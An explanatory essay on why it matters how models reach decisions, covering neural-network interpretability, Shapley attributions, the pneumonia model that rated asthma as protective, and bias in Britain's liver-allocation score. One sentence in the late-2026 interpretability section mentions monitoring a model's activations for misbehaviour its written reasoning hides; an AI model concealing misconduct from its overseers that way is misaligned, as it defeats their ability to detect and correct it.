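# Why it matters how neural networks reach decisions about organs, credit, jobs and engineering

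## What it means to understand a neural network's decision

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A model here is any procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will default, a ranking of job applicants or a steering angle. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others, especially deep neural networks, contain millions or billions of numbers set automatically from past examples, and even their developers struggle to explain a particular output. Organisations use both kinds in credit scoring, medicine, hiring and engineering.

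Courts and employers have long assumed that somebody can reconstruct how a decision was made. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the examples of a job candidate who sues for discrimination, a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit and a soldier who must explain an action to a court-martial. With a neural network, this assumption may fail because of how the network works.

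### What a network computes

A neural network consists of small units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals alone. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b then computes

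a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on past cases with known outcomes, measuring how far off the outputs are, and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error.

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. A lender wants to estimate default risk from two facts. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The network has three neurons and one output:

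h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

risk = 0.20 + 0.10h₁ + 0.30h₂ + 0.20h₃

The third neuron rises above zero only when income is low and a payment has been missed. The risk is therefore 0.20 with neither factor, 0.30 with low income only, 0.50 with a missed payment only, and 0.80 with both. Anyone can follow the reasoning of a network this small. Low income adds 0.10, a missed payment adds 0.30, and the combination adds a further 0.20.

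Now take a second network with different weights:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), g₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

risk = 0.20 + 0.10g₁ + 0.20g₂ + 0.40g₃

It returns the same four risks, so an applicant could not tell the two networks apart. But here low income enters the neuron g₂ with a weight of −1, and g₂ raises the risk. Someone who looked only at that weight would conclude that a low income helps an applicant. A weight has meaning only in combination with the others, which makes a network with billions of numbers much harder to interpret than one with a dozen.

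Rudner and Toner contrast neural networks with a linear model, which multiplies each input by one number and adds up the results. If such a model predicts salary from age and years of schooling, it has one parameter for each, and a reader can compare them (with some care, since age varies over a wider range). They also object to the phrase "black box", because researchers know precisely which operations a network performs and can print out every parameter. But researchers lack a way to link those numbers to things people care about, such as why the network labelled a cat as a dog. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same point about the networks behind chatbots, where each neuron does simple arithmetic that does not explain the network's behaviour.

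### Secrecy and complexity

People call an algorithm opaque either because its owner keeps it secret or because nobody can understand how it reaches its decisions. A lender might score applicants with a ten-line table of points and treat the table as a trade secret. The applicant cannot find out why the lender refused the loan, but any employee with access to the table can work it out in a minute. The developer of an open-weight model lets anybody download the full set of weights, but nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading them.

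A court or a regulator can remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure does little about complexity, which requires either a method of analysis or a simpler model. Firms can benefit from confusing the two, since a firm that cites the complexity of its algorithm may be keeping a simple formula secret. A regulator who gets access to the weights of a deep network still needs some way to analyse a very long list of numbers.

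Firms argue that if they disclosed their models, competitors would copy them and applicants would game them. The concern about gaming is somewhat reasonable when an input is only loosely connected to the outcome, since people can change the input and nothing else. It is much less reasonable for a factor such as missed payments, because an applicant who pays on time to improve their score really is a better risk.

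Secrecy also makes complex models harder to understand. Some explanation methods only require running the model on chosen inputs, while others require access to its internal numbers. An outsider who can neither run the model nor see those numbers cannot check the firm's explanation.

### Five uses of an explanation

People want explanations of a model for at least five purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another, so asking whether a model needs an explanation is too vague.

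Developers want to understand a network's decisions so that they can find errors before it is used. Testing alone can miss these errors because developers usually draw their test cases from the same records as the training data. A network that relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that holds in those records but is the wrong basis for a decision, will then pass the test. Rudner and Toner describe an image classifier that identifies a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. They know this from a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. A developer who has seen the map can guess that the classifier may have trouble with a boat on a trailer, but has to test it on photographs of such boats to confirm this.

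The search for unfair bias is similar, except that an auditor can learn a lot without an explanation of the model's decisions, by counting approvals and refusals in each group. An explanation can show where a disparity comes from. The model may use race or sex directly, or it may use a proxy, which is an input that stands in for another property. For example, the name of a college can stand in for race.

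The decision subject, the person the decision is about, wants to contest it. A description of the whole model is of limited help to her. If her file lists a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name, she needs to learn that the lender had it on record and that it counted against her. She may also want a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

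To assign responsibility for a harm, a court or an insurer must decide whether the fault lay in the data, the design of the model, or the person who acted on its output. This requires an accurate account of one past event. Good records of inputs, software versions and human actions may help as much as understanding the model.

Lastly, an operator who works beside a system, such as a doctor or a safety driver, wants to predict its failures. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) warn of the opposite dangers of automation bias, where people trust a system too much, and alarm fatigue, where they stop heeding its warnings. An explanation helps the operator if it leads her to override more of the wrong outputs without overriding more of the right ones, which researchers can measure. It must also arrive in time. In the white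 paper's example, a thorough explanation may come too late for a radiologist with a stroke patient.

The main dispute is over how much understanding a decision matters compared with accuracy. In their white paper, Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and gives no reasons, and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool. But among 1,000 patients, the tool would get 20 wrong and the physician 150, so anyone who prefers the physician on grounds of safety has to doubt the 2% figure. Such doubt is often reasonable, because the error rate was measured on particular patients in particular hospitals and may differ at the next hospital. An explanation is useful if it helps show whether the rate will hold there. It helps less with this when the test conditions closely match the conditions of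 use, though the patient may still want reasons. Ramachandram and colleagues themselves accept that low-stakes applications and perfectly reliable ones can do without explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its reasoning directly. Examples include linear models, points tables, short decision trees, and additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. A post hoc explanation, such as the saliency map of the sailboat, is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after the model is built.

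An inherently interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the calculation and can misrepresent it. Ramachandram and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose an interpretable model whenever it performs well enough, and Rudner and Toner gave much the same advice four years earlier. It is unclear whether interpretability reduces accuracy. The white paper includes the familiar diagram in which one falls as the other rises, but it also reports research that finds no necessary conflict between them over the whole process of building a model. One plausible reason is that developers who can read a model also notice mistakes in their data. However, no short formula performs nearly as well as a deep network on photographs, sound or free text.

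Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision ("the missed payment raised this applicant's risk"), while a global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, as the formula for the small network above does. Applicants and courts mostly need local explanations. A developer looking for errors needs a global explanation or many local ones, though even a thousand local explanations can miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of case.

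### Shapley values

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output. In the small default-risk model, the score for low income depends on whether it is added before or after the missed payment, and neither order is better justified. An applicant with both factors has a risk of 0.80, which is 0.60 above the risk of somebody with neither. Adding low income first raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, so its share of the 0.60 is 0.10. Adding it after the missed payment raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.80, so its share is 0.30.

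The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953, for players who must divide the winnings of a joint effort. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could enter. Write N for the set of all n inputs, S for any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The attribution to input i is

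φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every such group S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

| Order of entry | Rise from low income | Rise from missed payment |
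|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Missed payment first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The attributions of 0.20 and 0.40 sum to 0.60, the full rise. This is true for any model, and it is a large part of the method's appeal. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model and gives the same answer for both versions of the small network.

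The result is easy to misread. Low income alone adds 0.10 and a missed payment alone adds 0.30. The remaining 0.20 arises only when the two coincide, and the method splits it evenly between them, so the two attributions do not reveal the interaction. The applicant also cannot work out from them what would help. Without the missed payment, her risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, a drop of 0.50, although the attribution to that payment is 0.40.

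The answer also depends on what it means for an input to be "absent". Here it meant comparing her with an applicant who has neither factor. If the lender instead compares her with a typical customer who also has a low income, the attribution to income is zero and the missed payment accounts for 0.50. Both results are correct for their own comparison, so an attribution is incomplete unless the comparison is given with it. Exact calculation is also impractical when there are many inputs. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so practical software has to estimate the values by sampling or by using the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

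### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. It can be both, but people are much better at judging plausibility than faithfulness, and many methods produce plausible explanations too easily.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures. It made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some matched by chance. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues report that feature attribution and several other families of AI interpretability methods can yield sensible-looking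 explanations of networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned reasoning for an explanation to describe.

An easy check, then, is to run the method on a trained network and on a random one and see whether the explanations differ. Passing it does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further and treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against rival accounts of what the network computes.

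Expertise may not stop people from believing a plausible but false explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues cite 2023 work by Han and colleagues in which laypeople based their trust on how faithful an explanation was, while domain experts relied on how well it matched what they already believed. If that holds generally, experts may miss a model's errors, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look odd to them and they may distrust it. An unfaithful explanation can also harm the person the decision is about, who may spend her appeal disputing a factor that played no part.

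### Reading the inside of a network in late 2026

Another way to get a faithful account is to study the neurons themselves. For some years most researchers thought this hopeless, because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job, but other work supports the same view. In *Neurons as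 an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another model. Given only a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, in a test against random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

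Knowing what single neurons do is not enough to explain a decision, because many neurons act together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, or fragment of text, to keep its predictions nearly intact. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. His figure is far below Cammarata's 90%, but the two probably measure different things, since a person can label most of a machine's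 parts without knowing how they work together. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal.

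## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and their project produced the standard example of a fault that ordinary testing misses. Doctors hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics, which costs far less and is safer for people who are not very ill.

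### The network's lead over simpler models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the facts about a patient into a probability. The records gave 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built the models from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

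Each of the eight models picked out the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of them died. When the models picked out 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of each group died. Across all the group sizes that the study examined, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The neural network was among the best, but 4,352 test patients were too few to show that its small lead was real.

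The larger lead over logistic regression that people usually quote for neural networks comes from a different group of patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied 2,287 people in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, and predicted deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, so much of the gap may come from how the researchers fitted that model. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was statistically indistinguishable from the network's score.

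### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that, on one of the datasets, the rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana had worked on both of the earlier studies. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 46 facts included nothing about treatment, so a model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, presents this cause only as something researchers suspect.

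The researchers were planning a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network must have found it too. This is very likely, although nobody examined the network to confirm it. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from its inputs and retraining it, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, in which case the network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but in the form of a negative weight on asthma, which anyone could see and change.

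### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, in which each input has its own curve, and also allowed some pairs of inputs to have a joint effect. The formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so contributions can be added without pushing the risk below 0% or above 100%. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of inputs i and j. Logistic regression is the special case with no joint effects and a straight line for every fⱼ.

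The software first fits a curve for each input, using many small decision trees, and then searches for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the curves miss. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, of which the pneumonia model uses 10. A doctor can therefore inspect the whole model as 56 graphs, with 46 for the single inputs and 10 heat maps for the pairs. The graph for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Asthma has only two values, yes and no, so its graph is a single step. The software shifts every graph so that it averages zero across the training patients, so a doctor can delete one without biasing the predictions as a whole.

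A hypothetical patient illustrates how the terms combine. She is 45, has asthma and is breathing normally. Her hospital treats people at home if their predicted risk of death is below 5%.

| Term | As trained | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Breathing rate | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
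| Blood urea | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total (log odds) | −3.20 | −2.80 | −2.40 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + e^−total) | 3.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The trained model would recommend sending the patient home, but with the asthma term removed it would recommend admitting her to hospital. Removing the term means that asthma has no effect on her predicted risk, which probably still understates the danger. The records contain no asthma patients whom doctors treated at home, so a clinician can't use them to work out how much higher the estimate should be.

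This readable model was also the most accurate that Caruana and colleagues tested on these patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.854 for the same kind of model without pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not retrain a neural network, but they report that the old one had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the readable model.

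### What else the curves revealed

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more intensive care. The predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement, which can change a person's health insurance and activity. The second may arise because doctors treat the very old differently, or it may be a quirk of the model. The predicted risk appeared to fall above age 100, probably because there were so few patients that old.

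The graph for heart rate exposed a problem with the data. The model treated all rates from 40 to 120 the same, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

Wang and colleagues later built a tool for editing such graphs and used it to repair the pneumonia model in discussion with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump at age 86, and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. The tool showed that the patients affected by this edit were disproportionately women, as one would expect at that age.

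Editing has its own dangers. When Wang and colleagues tested the tool with seven data scientists, using a loan model, one worried that anybody could now draw whatever relationship they liked. Readers also notice only what looks wrong to them. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted something they already knew, but they would probably have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. Faults can go unnoticed in readable models this way, as they did in Britain's score for allocating donor livers.

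### True in the records, wrong as a basis for treatment

The developers could not have caught the asthma fault by testing the model on patient records they had set aside, because those records came from the same hospitals, which had sent those asthma patients to intensive care too. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk would then match the death rate in records from such hospitals. Fixing the fault would even lower the model's test score, because a model that rated asthma patients as high risk would predict deaths that did not occur.

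The model estimates the risk of death under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send somebody home needs to know the risk of death at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote in their 1997 study that their approach had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They said the ideal experiment, assigning patients to home or hospital at random, would be unethical. The 2005 study made a similar assumption when it estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, but doctors had admitted 132 of those 394, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

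More data of the same kind would not have helped, and the records already covered 78 hospitals. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves, in a simplified setting, that high accuracy on past data, including data from elsewhere, does not guarantee that acting on a model helps patients. Checking the model's accuracy after it comes into use can also mislead. In the paper's example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. It stops giving radiotherapy to people with fast-growing tumours, who respond best to it. These patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC stays high or rises. The pneumonia model's AUC would probably have fallen, because asthma patients with a low predicted risk would have started dying at home. Doctors could have found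 the fault from that fall, but only after those patients had died.

### Should proven reliability be enough?

The philosopher Alex London objected in 2019 to the lesson people usually draw from this case. He pointed out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate. In a talk, Caruana (2017) took the opposite view. He imagined a model trained on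 a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still be unsafe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it.

London also argues that the pneumonia model's prediction was correct, since asthma patients who receive standard care do have a lower risk of death. In his view, the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needs the care, which is a different task. He proposes approving each system only for the task on which it has passed a test, and running trials that measure what happens to patients.

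London is right about where the mistake lay, but his comparison with aspirin does not support using the network. Researchers can test aspirin by giving it to people and seeing whether their pain goes away, which tests the action itself. The network had passed only a test of how well it predicted outcomes, on patients whose doctors had never seen its advice. By London's own standard it was unproven, and he would presumably have wanted a trial before anyone relied on it.

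Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial in 1997, in which some doctors would get a prediction model and others would not. Their 2005 paper cites a trial of this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which a model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But a trial can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose doctors follow a model's advice for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have asthma, and the risk of death for those 50 rises from 5% to 20%. That means seven or eight extra deaths in a total of about 110, and the total could easily vary by ten through chance. Counting the asthma patients separately would probably reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing it. Researchers can use the graphs for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain to see which groups to count before the trial puts anyone at risk.

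To use the readable model this way, the researchers needed only to see that it treated asthma as protective, and doctors could supply the likely reason. Nobody had to know how asthma affects an infected lung, which is the kind of knowledge London says medicine lacks. London's warning about lost accuracy is more serious, because a less accurate model also harms patients. But the additive model lost little or no accuracy on these records, so this case doesn't show what a hospital should do when the only readable model is much less accurate.

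## Britain's score for allocating donor livers

Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has used a statistical formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to decide which adult gets the first offer of many donor livers. Its models are readable, like the pneumonia model whose asthma fault was easy to correct because it lay in one number with the wrong sign. But the score put younger patients at a disadvantage, and for its first few years it rarely directed a liver to anyone with liver cancer.

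The score comes from regression models, which combine weighted facts about a patient and a donor. It uses no neural network, and liver allocation elsewhere doesn't seem to use one either. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) report that most countries have relied on MELD, a basic formula for how urgently a patient needs a liver, or on variants of it. They describe machine learning only as a proposal for improving predictions about transplant patients.

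### From two survival curves to an offer

Before 2018 a donor liver usually went first to the local transplant centre, and most centres gave it to their sickest suitable patient, as measured by UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, wanted a national scheme that also accounted for how much each patient would gain. In 2014 its working group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, the difference between how long a patient would live with the liver on offer and how long they would live without a transplant.

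NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff at the launch, sets out the calculation. One model estimates the patient's chance of still being alive at each moment of the next five years without a transplant. Another does the same on the assumption that the patient receives this particular liver. Each produces a survival curve, which starts at 100% and falls over time. The area under a curve is the average time that such a patient would live within the five years, and the score is the difference between the two areas:

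TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt

Here S_T(t) is the chance of being alive t years after the transplant, and S_W(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without one. In practice the score is in days, and its maximum is 1,826, or five years. A negative score means that the models predict a longer life without this liver.

The models use Cox regression, a standard method in medical statistics. It starts from a baseline curve S₀(t) and bends it up or down according to a weighted sum of the inputs:

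S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ)

If the baseline chance of surviving a year on the waiting list is 80% and a patient's weighted sum makes the exponent 2, her predicted chance is 0.80², or 64%. A positive weight therefore shortens predicted survival and a negative weight lengthens it.

At the launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. They included the patient's age, sex, type of liver disease and blood test results, and the donor's age, cause of death and history of diabetes. The waiting-list model uses only facts about the patient. Because the transplant model also uses facts about the donor, a patient's score changes with every liver. NHS Blood and Transplant built separate versions of both models for patients with and without liver cancer, making four formulas. It built the waiting-list versions from the records of 3,859 patients without liver cancer and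 660 with it, and the transplant versions from the records of 2,495 and 430 respectively.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules and lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The score applies mainly to livers from brain-dead donors. These livers are offered first to the most urgent cases, certain children and people who need several organs. If none of them takes the liver, software randomly chooses between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main list, which is for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The other list is for people with less common conditions and ranks them by waiting time.

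On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies rules about blood groups, and ranks the remaining patients by score. The first offer goes to the named patient at the top, whose transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient. Once the liver has been turned down for seven named patients for reasons related to the donor or the organ, all centres can bid for it at the same time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are instead offered to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

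### What the five-year limit does to younger patients

Two invented patients show how much depends on the five-year limit. Both are waiting when a suitable liver becomes available.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant, counting up to five | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Years of life with a transplant, counting up to five | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Benefit, counting up to five years** | **0.5** | **2.4** |
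| Years of life without a transplant, no limit | 9 | 2.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant, no limit | 35 | 14 |
| **Benefit, no limit** | **26** | **11.5** |

Under the score, the liver would go to the older patient, who gains 2.4 years within the five-year limit, compared with 0.5 for the younger patient. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient gains more than twice as much as the older one, but nearly all of that gain comes after the fifth year and is not included in the score.

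The limit also makes expected survival after a transplant similar for most patients. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so expected survival within the limit is around 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the transplant model hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon each patient would die without a transplant, although its supporters had presented the estimate of life after transplant as the main reason for adopting it.

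*National Liver Offering Scheme*, an internal NHS Blood and Transplant paper from May 2020, reports a result that fits this criticism. When its statisticians tested the score's inputs on newer data, the patient's age significantly predicted survival on the waiting list but not survival after a transplant, both for people with cancer and for those without. That is plausible over five years, but age matters a great deal over thirty. Age therefore affects the score mainly by raising older patients' predicted risk of dying soon without a transplant.

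The developers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. They built the models in 2014, and their cancer records began in 2009, so the records covered even the earliest of those patients for only about five years. During the official consultation in 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group pointed out that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients." The group could work this out from a description of what the formulas predicted, without access to the formulas themselves.

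A model's target variable is the quantity its developers train it to predict. The scheme aimed to increase the years of life gained from donated livers, but its target variable was survival within five years. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do, whereas public explanations of algorithms tend to concentrate on the inputs. For example, when the liver score was launched, PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, told patients that the score took account of features such as age, time on the waiting list and blood test results. A 30-year-old who read that age counted in a scheme meant to gain years of life would naturally have assumed that it counted in her favour.

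### Sarah Meredith and the online calculator

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, whose story Narayanan and colleagues retell. She found out by accident that the score existed and would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors didn't know even the basics about it. No doctor could override it, and there was no appeals process. When she asked the National Health Service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

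Meredith eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Anybody could enter a patient's details and get a score. She realised how heavily the score favoured older patients when she used it.

Researchers call this kind of investigation probing. They run a model on one case, change a single input, run it again and compare the results. Probing doesn't require knowing the model's weights, and it works equally well on a neural network. It can also show a patient how the system treats someone like her, which is the question she is most likely to ask. Narayanan and colleagues take this as evidence that inscrutable algorithms are a myth. They are right about Meredith's case, since the obstacle was that nobody had given her a way to run the formula.

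In 2024 several of the liver doctors and data scientists who had criticised the score published a study of how common the problem was. It covered 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data, calculated everyone's score, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

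| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD and two versions of MELD, one from the United States and one from Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the waiting-list model. The older group's predicted survival in the five years after a transplant is even slightly longer than the younger group's.

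Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The study supports the weaker claim that many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to reach a score likely to bring an offer. Some older patients could reach that score with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for a transplant. Patients from one unit are adequate for measuring how the score behaves, but the study could not measure how accurate the predictions were.

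Probing also has limits as a way of finding faults. Inputs interact, so a change that raises one patient's score may lower another's, and 28 inputs form 378 pairs. Someone also has to think of trying the change that would expose a fault. The calculator can show a pattern but not whether it is a mistake, since older patients, for example, may really die sooner without a transplant. Meredith also had to know that the score stopped counting at five years to see what it leaves out.

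### How having cancer raised predicted survival

The second fault was that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it, as *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) showed. Predicting longer survival without a transplant lowers the predicted benefit of having one. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to people with cancer.

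The score used one formula for people with cancer and another for people without, each with its own baseline curve and weights. The effect of having cancer was therefore the difference between the two formulas. In a single formula, cancer would have had its own weight, and a doctor could have noticed that the sign was wrong.

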